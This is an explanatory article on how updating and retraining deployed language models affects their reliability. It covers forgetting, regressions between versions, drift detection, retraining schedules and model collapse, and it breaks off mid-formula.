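# Updating and retraining deployed AI models: how repeated changes affect their reliability

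## What an update changes, and how a model can get worse by being improved

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Companies build these models into chat assistants, coding tools and customer services, and keep changing them while the service runs. They train the model on newer text, correct its errors, tune it on feedback, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new documents or replace it with a successor. An update is any deliberate change to a system in use that can alter its answers. Most updates fix something, but many also break something that used to work, often while the average score goes up. A system may go through dozens of updates, and each one could remove abilities that its users rely on.

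### How developers build a language model

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts these weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Everything the model can do on its own depends on the resulting weights, and it has no separate file of facts that an engineer could open and correct. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

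Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the network learns language, facts and some skill at reasoning by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example prompts paired with the desired answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

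Few developers publish the size of each training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining on about 5.5 trillion tokens, together with two shorter stages that followed, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. SFT, RL and a stage of training on preferences between answers took about nine more days. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million. The later stages also need far less data. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.3 million SFT examples and 200,000 preference pairs. The expense of starting again from nothing is much of the reason companies prefer to train an existing checkpoint a little further, and much of the trouble with updates comes from this further training.

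### What can change after release

Once a model goes into service, its developer normally freezes the weights. Correcting a chatbot doesn't change them, and an assistant that seems to remember its user is looking up notes in a separate database, as Transformer's general-audience article *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The article adds that if every comment altered the weights, hostile users could train the model to be racist, and well-meaning ones would gradually erode its original training. Freezing the weights also means the developer knows that the version in use is the one it tested.

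A model that is not updated loses accuracy as the world changes, a problem called staleness. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes updating as a dilemma, because repeating pretraining on a larger dataset costs too much to do often, while repeated rounds of cheaper training often damage abilities the model already had. The paper proposes a scheduled offline phase in which a model moves recent information into newly activated weights. Google presented the method on 27 October 2026, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* still treats its use in Google's products as a possibility.

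Some developers already update weights very often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model that the software company Cursor retrains on its users' reactions, producing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Cursor tests each checkpoint before release because it may be worse than the last in unexpected ways. In a post about an earlier model, Cursor says that most other providers instead release a new named model every few months.

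The weights are only one part of what a user deals with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with an interface, filters and web access. A developer can leave the weights alone and change the standing instructions (the prompt), the documents the system consults or the software that runs the model. It can also use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. All of these changes have side effects. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks individual test questions through successive revisions of a prompt. It separates the answers each revision corrects from those it spoils, since the two can cancel out and leave the average almost unchanged.

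In retrieval augmentation, a component called the retriever searches a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals or the whole web, each time a user asks a question. It picks the passages that seem most relevant, and the system adds them to the prompt before the model answers. An editor can then correct a fact in minutes by replacing a document, without retraining the model. But the answer now depends on the collection and the retriever as well as the weights, and a change to either can break it. For example, a new document may push a better one out of the results.

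A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them to process each token. This lets the model be very large without using all of its weights for every token. Composer 2.5, a later version of Cursor's coding model, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them per token, about 3%, according to the news item *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A developer can put new knowledge in chosen experts or add new experts for it. But if training shifts the router, it can send a token to different experts, and the model's answer can change even though the experts are the same as before.

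### Why learning one thing can damage another

A toy network with three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*, shows how training a model to fix one answer can break another. Its answer to one question is *a* + *b*, which should be 2, and its answer to a second is *b* + *c*, which should be 4. With all three weights at 1, the network answers 2 both times, so it gets the first question right and the second wrong. Suppose we then train it on only the second question. Training follows the gradient, the direction that reduces the error fastest. Since *b* and *c* contribute equally to the second answer, both rise to 2. This corrects the second answer to 4, but it also changes the first to 3, because both answers depend on *b*.

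The network could have answered both questions correctly with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3. But the training was based only on the error on the second question, so it did not favour values that also worked for the first.

The same reasoning carries over to a network of any size. Write *L* for the error on an old task, *g*ₒ for the gradient of that error, and *g*ₙ for the gradient of the error on the new task. A training step of size η changes the weights by −η*g*ₙ, and the error on the old task then changes by approximately

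Δ*L* ≈ −η (*g*ₒ · *g*ₙ) + ½ η² (*g*ₙᵀ *H* *g*ₙ)

where *H* holds the second derivatives of *L*, a measure of how sharply the old error rises as the weights move. If the two gradients point the same way, the first term is negative and learning the new task helps the old one. If they point in opposite directions, it hurts. For an ability that the model has already learned as well as it can, *g*ₒ is close to zero and the second term decides, and at such a point that term cannot be negative. The damage then depends on how far the step moves the weights in directions to which the old ability is sensitive. All of the harm in the three-weight example comes from this second term.

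A language model has billions of weights instead of three, but each still affects many abilities, so a training step that improves one ability can change others. When a model loses earlier abilities or knowledge through training on something new, this is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after training a small network on sums that involved adding one and then on sums that involved adding two. A single round of training on the new sums was enough to spoil its answers to the old ones. Networks that trained on old and new material together did not have this problem.

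One way to reduce forgetting is to mix some old training data into the new, a method called replay. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists replay among the most common methods in practical systems. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old abilities, or give each new task its own weights. All of these methods have to balance stability, which means preserving what the model can already do, against plasticity, its capacity to learn more. The more freely training can change the weights, the faster the model learns, but the more it may forget. How much it forgets also depends heavily on the training method and the data, so knowing the mechanism isn't enough to predict how bad a given update will be.

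Jiang and colleagues argue that many rounds of adaptation also make a network's internal representations rigid, so that it becomes worse at learning new material. Repeated updates could therefore damage a model's old abilities and make new ones harder to add.

### Three different things called drift

Engineers often say a deployed model has "drifted" when its answers get worse. The word covers three situations with different causes. An assistant that answers questions about income tax can illustrate all three.

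Three kinds of change can affect how well a deployed tax assistant performs. The world can change, as when Parliament raises the tax-free allowance and the assistant keeps quoting the old figure. The users' questions can change, as when the company opens the service to landlords, who ask about rental income, a subject on which the assistant was always weak. Average quality then falls even though every old question still gets its old answer. Finally, the supplier can replace the underlying model, and a question whose correct answer is the same gets a different reply. Only in this last case has the model changed, and customers of commercial models have limited control over it. Xu and Wu (2026) note in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that vendors retire old versions on a published schedule, and customers who built on them must move to a successor or lose access.

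A test can tell these cases apart if it holds the right things fixed. If the system answers the same questions again and its score against the same reference answers falls by more than chance would explain, something in the system has changed. This test can't reveal staleness, because its reference answers age along with the model. Finding stale answers requires up-to-date reference answers, and finding a shift in use requires a fresh sample of what people ask. Updates are a response to staleness and shifts in use, but they also cause the third kind of drift, a change in the system itself.

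### Counting what an update fixes and breaks

When the old and new versions answer the same test question, there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 840 correctly.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | Kept: 740 | Broken: 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | Fixed: 100 | Still wrong: 100 |

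*Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) uses the same four groups and calls the fixed cases positive flips and the broken ones negative flips. Two figures summarise the table:

net change = fixed − broken = 100 − 60 = +40

negative flip rate = broken ÷ (kept + broken) = 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5%

A report of the average would show a rise from 80% to 84%, but not that about one in thirteen of the old version's correct answers is now wrong. Readers couldn't work this out from the average, because a net gain of 40 could also come from 40 answers fixed and none broken, or from 200 fixed and 160 broken. In this example, the same rise is consistent with any negative flip rate from 0 to 20%.

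Papers divide by different totals, so their figures are easy to misread. The formula above follows *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026). *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of negative flips in image classifiers, divides by all test cases, which gives 6% here. *MUSCLE* (2024) also describes "backward trust compatibility", the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one keeps, which is 92.5% here.

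An update can break cases the old model got right without any forgetting. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data, which differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the images, yet their results differed on 10.4% of them. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one network with the other breaks 5.2% of all cases, or about 6.6% of those the first got right, without improving accuracy. The two networks had learned to make different errors, and the same can happen when a developer trains a successor from scratch. Yan and colleagues observe that the only trivial way to guarantee no negative flips is to copy the old model, which also fixes none of its errors.

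Language models show the same pattern, sometimes on easy questions. Sheng and Lu compared Qwen2.5 with its successor, Qwen3, in an open model family from China. Qwen3 was on average four percentage points more accurate across the test families, but it got some questions wrong that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In a school arithmetic problem about a teacher with five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, Qwen2.5 correctly gave a total of $7,425. Qwen3 gave $2,925, the total if the five weekday classes are counted once instead of five times.

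A developer cannot find the damage from an update just by rechecking the answers the old model was least confident about. Sheng and Lu ranked questions by the old model's confidence to test whether low confidence predicted which answers would break in five updates. On a broad multiple-choice test, it did so fairly well, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one set of programming tasks, the scores were 0.44 to 0.64, close to guessing, though each update broke only 10 to 17 of those tasks.

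A single broken answer may also be due to chance, because many models vary in how they answer the same question. Asking each question many times reduces most of this uncertainty. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) used this method on models with 7 to 8 billion weights and found reliable changes on 21% of questions after a minor update of Llama, Meta's open model family, and on 28% after a change of generation in Qwen. Xu and Wu then used it on OpenAI's commercial models, putting 900 questions 50 times each to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. In all nine of their comparisons, some questions improved and others got worse. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, while 11.3% of the questions improved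 and 8.3% got worse.

Whether an update counts as breaking something depends partly on how strictly the answers are marked. On the same instruction test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below it under marking that allowed surface differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format would stop working after the update.

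The effects of successive updates do not simply add up either. On Xu and Wu's olympiad mathematics test, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on 6% of questions, and Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on 15%, but Sol did worse than GPT-5.4 on only 5%. The first update had probably fixed much of what the second broke. On the instruction test, however, Sol did worse than GPT-5.4 on 13.3% of questions, the same share as against GPT-5.5. A developer who compares each version only with the one before it cannot tell whether an update's losses undo recent gains or leave the model worse than it was two versions earlier.

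## Deciding when to update and which part to change

Every update can break something, so a developer has to weigh that risk against the harm from leaving the model unchanged. That harm depends on how quickly the model becomes outdated, which is hard to measure.

### How fast an untouched model loses accuracy

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of predictions about household finances, lists June 2026 as the cutoff for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The model has to look up or guess anything that happened later.

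The often quoted figure that 91% of models get worse with age comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). Vela, Sharp and colleagues paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets on flight delays, hospital waiting times, weather and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs, they simulated thousands of deployments, training the model on one year of data and testing it after a random delay. Error grew with age in 91% of the pairs. The figure doesn't measure how fast error grew, and none of the models was a language model. The patterns also varied widely, even on the same weather data, where a linear model stayed accurate for years while a neural network worked well for about a year and then began to fail.

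Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested how well 20 language models detect hate speech in Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022. This drop does not show that the model had become outdated, because the study varied the age of the text and kept the model the same, and GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, later than any of the posts.

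The share of hateful posts also fell, from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. This can be calculated from the scores of one small model in the study that never labelled anything hateful. When hateful posts are rarer, false alarms make up more of what a model flags, so its F1 score falls even if it distinguishes hateful from harmless posts as well as before. The published scores imply that GPT-4o caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years and wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless ones in 2017 and 36% in 2022. If neither rate had changed, its F1 score would still have dropped to about 0.63, so most of the apparent decline comes from hateful posts becoming rarer.

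In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) came closer to measuring staleness. They generated about 31,500 questions from the daily news of 2020 to 2024, each phrased as a prediction. Over those five years the models' performance fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. Part of the fall reflects a shift from recalling events to predicting them, since the models had probably read about many of the earlier events in training.

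The result also depends on the kind of question. *Test of Time* (2025) built two tests from one collection of scientific papers. Most models did worse on papers published after their cutoff when answering fill-in-the-blank questions in the papers' own words, but not when answering multi-step questions written by a language model. This may be because the multi-step questions rely more on reasoning, which goes out of date more slowly than facts.

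Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small models, each on web text from a single year. Prediction loss grew smoothly as the test text got further from the model's training year, and it grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text. But when they tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on more recent material, both did worse in a task about scientific citations and better in a test about news articles.

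So there is no general rate at which models become outdated. Developers have to measure it on the questions their own service receives, and those measurements also go out of date. Thomas and colleagues predicted a model's score on a coding test for the next month from an earlier score. Their error more than doubled when the earlier score was twelve months old instead of one.

### What a drift alarm can and cannot show

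Measuring a model's accuracy requires correct answers to compare its outputs with, and these are often slow or expensive to get. Many engineers therefore monitor the inputs instead. A drift detector compares recent inputs with an older reference sample and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount.

One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts both samples into the same bins. If *q*ᵢ is the old share of inputs in bin *i* and *p*ᵢ the new share, then

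PSI = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Suppose questions from landlords rise from 10% to 30% of what people ask a tax assistant. With two bins, landlords and everyone else, the population stability index is 0.2 × ln 3 + (−0.2) × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.27, which is above the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. Free text doesn't come sorted into bins, but software can turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An engineer can train a small classifier to tell old questions from new ones by their embeddings. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the questions have changed.

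Some drift alarms are due to chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing changed. With 50 cases a day, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it did so on an average of 1.6 days. Fifty cases spread over ten bins leave about five in each, so few that chance alone makes the shares look different. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at either size. Maximum mean discrepancy raised about as few false alarms, but it also missed nearly all the real changes that Singh introduced.

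Even a correct drift alarm does not prove that a model's accuracy has fallen. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their detector raised an alarm during the first wave, but the diagnostic model's average performance across 14 conditions stayed stable. Although an average can hide a decline on one condition, a hospital that retrained its model because of the alarm would have had no evidence that retraining was needed.

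The opposite error, missing a real change, matters more for language models. For example, a new tax-free allowance changes the correct answer but not the question people ask. The distribution of inputs, P(*X*), stays the same while the relation between inputs and answers, P(*Y*|*X*), changes, so a detector that monitors only inputs cannot pick up the change.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) used simple classifiers on simulated data to measure the effects of failing to retrain when it is needed and retraining when it is not. When the rule linking inputs to answers changed, a model that never adapted averaged 60.4% accuracy, against 86.2% for one that retrained after each alarm. When only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Telling the two cases apart requires correct answers for recent inputs, so the diagnosis is delayed if those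 answers arrive late. An alarm triggered by changed inputs is therefore most useful as a reason to check a fresh sample of the model's answers, which can show whether an update is needed.

### Retraining on a schedule or on a trigger

A developer can retrain at fixed intervals or wait for a trigger, such as a drift alarm or a fall in measured accuracy. Retraining at fixed intervals is easy to plan for, but it happens regardless of whether anything has changed. Triggers tie retraining to events, but most don't factor in the cost of retraining.

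Regol, Schwinn and colleagues compared these approaches in *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) by adding the cost of retraining to the cost of wrong predictions. On Australian electricity price data, a fixed schedule and a common drift trigger each retrained about once per run, whether retraining was cheap or expensive, and their total costs barely differed. With perfect knowledge of the future, the best plan was to retrain 5.6 times on average when retraining was cheap and never when it was expensive. A third method forecast the accuracy of the old and retrained models and factored in the cost of retraining. It retrained 2.5 times on average in the cheap case and 0.1 times in the expensive one, and it had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets.

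Rahman and Tabassum (2026) argue in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* that frequent retraining does not always keep performance steady. They tested a loan-default model over nine years and measured how much its quality varied from year to year. The variation was 0.0309 with yearly retraining and 0.0286 with a policy that acted only on signs of trouble.

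This is weak evidence. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap almost completely, and yearly retraining ranked borrowers by risk better. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the trigger's thresholds using the same nine years they tested it on, which favours the trigger. Some of their other figures are inconsistent. They report a cost of 12 units for the triggered policy, but its one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7 at their own prices. For the model that was never updated, the reported estimate falls outside its own uncertainty range.

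A much larger study, Zanotti's *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), supports the general point. It tested ten forecasting methods on three collections with tens of thousands of time series, mostly retail sales, at retraining intervals from one week to a year. With less retraining, forecasts for a given date were just as steady and often steadier, because each retraining shifts a model's predictions a little. Even with no retraining for a year, the average forecasts lost less than 5% in accuracy, although estimates of uncertainty worsened more in some cases. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that forecasts were most accurate with retraining every three to four weeks for one retailer's data and every eight to ten weeks for another collection.

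However, these forecasting models had the advantage of receiving the latest sales figures as inputs every time, even when their weights stayed the same. That makes them more like a language model with up-to-date documents than one that relies only on its weights, so we can't assume the 5% applies to a model without retrieval.

### A simple formula for the interval

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) treats the decision as a trade-off between the staleness cost of keeping an old model and the cost of retraining it. A simple version of this trade-off gives a best interval between updates.

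Suppose that a freshly updated model loses nothing to staleness and that the loss then grows steadily, so that after *t* months it is running at *st* per month. Over an interval of *T* months, the loss adds up to *sT*²/2. Each update costs *c*, which includes computing, staff time, testing and the harm done by any regressions (things the update breaks). The average cost per month is then

*A*(*T*) = *sT*/2 + *c*/*T*

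Longer intervals raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

*T*\* = √(2*c*/*s*)

With *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 4, the best interval is √16 = 4 months, and the average cost is 2 units per month. Updating every two or eight months would cost 2.5 units per month, only 25% more, so rough estimates of *s* and *c* are good enough to start with. If regressions proved more harmful and raised *c* to 9, the best interval would be six months.

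The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Staleness may come in jumps. A new tax year makes many answers wrong on one day, and a sensible schedule would follow the calendar.
- A new model is already somewhat stale on release, because preparing and testing it takes time. A constant delay adds to the total cost without changing the best interval.
- The cost *c* may not stay the same. A long wait can make the next update larger and riskier, and damage from many small updates can build up.
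- Some errors are too serious to wait for an average. A wrong drug dose needs correcting at once, whatever the formula gives.

The formula also treats the system as a single unit that is either updated or not, but a developer can change one part quickly and leave another unchanged for a year.

### Choosing what to change

The six main ways to update a deployed system differ in how fast they are, how easily they can be undone and how much of the system's behaviour they affect. The times below are rough and exclude testing.

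| Route | Speed | Reversibility | Reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt** | Minutes to hours | Easy: restore the old text | Tone, format and rules; a few facts | A new instruction spoils answers to other requests |
| **Documents** | Minutes to days | Easy: restore the old files and search index | Facts that the retriever can find | The retriever misses the right passage, or the model ignores it |
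| **Single-fact edit** | Minutes | Easy at first; harder once later edits build on it | One fact in the weights | Related facts stay wrong; many edits cause wider damage |
| **Fine-tuning** | Hours to days | Reload the old checkpoint or remove the LoRA matrices | A skill, task or style | The model loses abilities that the examples did not cover |
| **Continued pretraining** | Days to weeks | Reload the old checkpoint | Broad knowledge of a period or subject | The model gains some facts and loses others |
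| **Whole new model** | Months to build; days or weeks to adopt | Possible while the old model remains available | Everything | New errors in scattered places; old prompts work less well |

Reloading an earlier checkpoint also removes every later improvement to the weights. If the first of three updates introduced a fault and the developer finds it only after the third, they may have to choose between keeping the fault and repeating the two good updates.

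It is usually best to start with the easiest change that could fix the problem. If a tax-free allowance changes, that means giving the assistant a new document. If the assistant handles rental income badly, new documents may help, but if it has the right documents and still reasons wrongly, it probably needs fine-tuning or a better model. New documents also don't fully solve the problem of outdated knowledge. When Dai and colleagues gave their models recent news articles, the models became more accurate, but their accuracy still declined over time.

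Continued pretraining changes a model more broadly than supplying it with new documents does, and it need not be very expensive for a small model. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models of 1 to 8 billion weights with newer web text, using a single machine with eight chips. LoRA with large enough added matrices worked as well as training all the weights. But on true-or-false questions about events after Llama 3.1 8B's original cutoff, the update changed 16.0% of all the model's answers from wrong to right and 14.2% from right to wrong.

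Because the routes differ so much in cost, each can have its own interval. With *s* = 0.5, the best interval is 0.2 months, or about six days, for a document change that costs 0.01 units, and 20 months for a new model that costs 100 units. In practice *s* differs between routes, because each repairs only some of the staleness. Frequent document updates also leave less for a new model to fix, so a team with good retrieval can change its weights less often, unless its supplier retires the model first.

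## Choosing the data for the next round of training

A developer retraining a deployed model can get plenty of data from its use at little cost: conversation logs, corrections and the model's own answers. The developer can also add material that has appeared on the web since the last round. None of this is a fair sample of what the model should learn, and a growing share of it was written by language models.

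### How each source skews the next round

Usage logs contain real questions, but only from people who have kept using the model. If a tax assistant handles rental income badly, landlords may give up on it, leaving few questions about rent in the logs. A developer who samples training data in proportion to how often each subject appears in the logs will train the next version even less on the subject the assistant handles worst.

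Corrections have the opposite bias. People correct the errors they notice, so a set of corrections contains many obvious mistakes, few subtle ones and almost nothing that the model already did well. Training on corrections alone therefore risks making the model worse at what it already got right, as in the three-weight network. Ratings such as a thumbs-up add another bias, because people also reward answers for being pleasant.

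New web text keeps a model current, but much of it now comes from other models. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures include pages that a person wrote and a model only polished, so they don't measure how much of the web is worthless.

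The estimated share of machine-written text varies widely with the choice of sites. It is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .edu and .gov, and more than twice as high on the least-linked sites as on the most-linked ones. A developer who wants recent text on an obscure subject will often have to take it from the small sites where machine-written text is most common.

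### How a model shapes the data it later learns from

The model's own answers are the cheapest training material, and developers often reuse them on purpose. Reusing them also carries the model's habits into the next round of training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, a growing tendency to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. A reward that OpenAI had designed for an optional "Nerdy" personality caused much of the increase. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, this reward scored answers that mentioned the creatures higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

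During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a loop in which RL made the habit more common, some of the model's outputs became examples for SFT, and training on those examples strengthened the habit further. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company doesn't report how much of the increase came from reused outputs and how much from the reward itself. Still, a false belief or a common programming error could spread the same way, and would be harder to notice than the creature words.

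A model's output can also become training data after someone publishes it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes how a coding model writes a program, a programmer adds it to a public repository, and the repository enters the training data of the next model. The model's developer may not know that the new model is learning from the old one's work. Machine-written pages reach the document collections of retrieval systems in much the same way.

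### Model collapse in its simplest form

Successive models trained on the outputs of earlier ones can lose variety and accuracy, a problem researchers call model collapse. A normal distribution (a bell curve) is enough to show why.

Start with a normal distribution of variance σ₀² and draw *n* = 100 samples from it. Fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then throw the samples away, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is on average a little too small:

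E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/*n*) E[σ²ₜ], and therefore E[σ²ₜ] = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ σ₀²

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation. After 100 generations, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of it remains, or about 37%.

That average overstates how much variance is left in a typical run. A few runs keep a large variance and pull the average up, while the median run keeps only about 13% of the original. Statisticians can correct the estimate by multiplying it by 100/99, which keeps the expected variance constant. Even then, the median run's variance falls to about 36% of the original after 100 generations, because random changes multiply. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value. The mean also drifts by around a tenth of the current standard deviation with each fit, and nothing corrects this drift once the original samples are gone.

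Rare cases can vanish. Something that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If the next model copies the frequencies in that sample, it will never produce the missing item, and neither will any model after it. Larger samples slow the loss of both rare cases and variance. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance takes a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value.

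### The 2024 experiment with language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* the year after a preprint. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They name two causes besides the sampling error in the bell-curve example: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit. For normal distributions with the corrected variance estimate, they prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 while the expected distance from the original grows without limit.

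Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text from Wikipedia. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. The model then wrote continuations of the training passages, and the next model was trained on those continuations. The process was repeated for nine generations. Perplexity on real text rose, though the later models still learned part of the task. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

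Part of the narrowing came from how the models generated text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) explains that common settings in commercial services, such as a low "temperature" and a cut-off on improbable words, have a similar effect because they remove rare material before the next model is trained on it.

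### Replacing real data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example, each generation's samples replace the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if synthetic data joins the real data instead. They used linear regression, in which a model predicts *y* from *d* input numbers by giving each a weight. The first model learns from *T* real examples with noise of variance σ². Every later round adds *T* examples whose answers come from the latest model, plus fresh noise. After *n* rounds, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is

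replacing: *E* = *K* × *n*

accumulating: *E* = *K* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < *K* × π²/6

where *K* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1), the error of the first model. Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had derived the formula for replacing data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the one for accumulating it. The constant π²/6 is about 1.645, so with accumulation the error never exceeds the first model's by more than 64.5%, however many rounds follow.

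Accumulating data limits the error because it dilutes the noise in each new batch. By round *i*, the newest batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise shifts the weights by 1/*i* as much as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. With σ² = 1, *d* = 10 and *T* = 111, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 rounds it is 10 if each batch replaces the last, and 0.163 if the batches accumulate. The larger dataset explains only part of this difference. If a developer discards the old data but makes each synthetic batch as large as the accumulated set would have been, the error is about 0.52 after 100 rounds and keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

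Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 million to 125 million weights, trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Test error rose over the generations when model-written stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to them. OpenAI's models had written the original stories, so the experiment tested the effect of keeping the original data, not of keeping human text. The result was weaker for a model that generates pictures of faces. Its error rose slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

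*Context Collapse* (2026) extends the regression bound to inputs that differ from round to round. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies maximum likelihood more generally and finds that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also gives examples in which models collapse arbitrarily fast when those assumptions don't hold.

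### Which assumption fits practice

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers, which explains much of the disagreement. They argue that accumulation is the more realistic assumption for pretraining, because existing internet data isn't deleted after a model is trained. Datasets have also grown and filtering has improved. In the simplest version of the theory, the time to total collapse grows with the amount of data, and they estimate that at the scale of the web it would take trillions of models. They therefore don't expect a catastrophic rise in average error, but they do expect models to lose rare material, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly.

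The opposing case comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They studied regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data and found that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. When data are plentiful, the extra error is roughly

extra error ≈ *p*² × *D*

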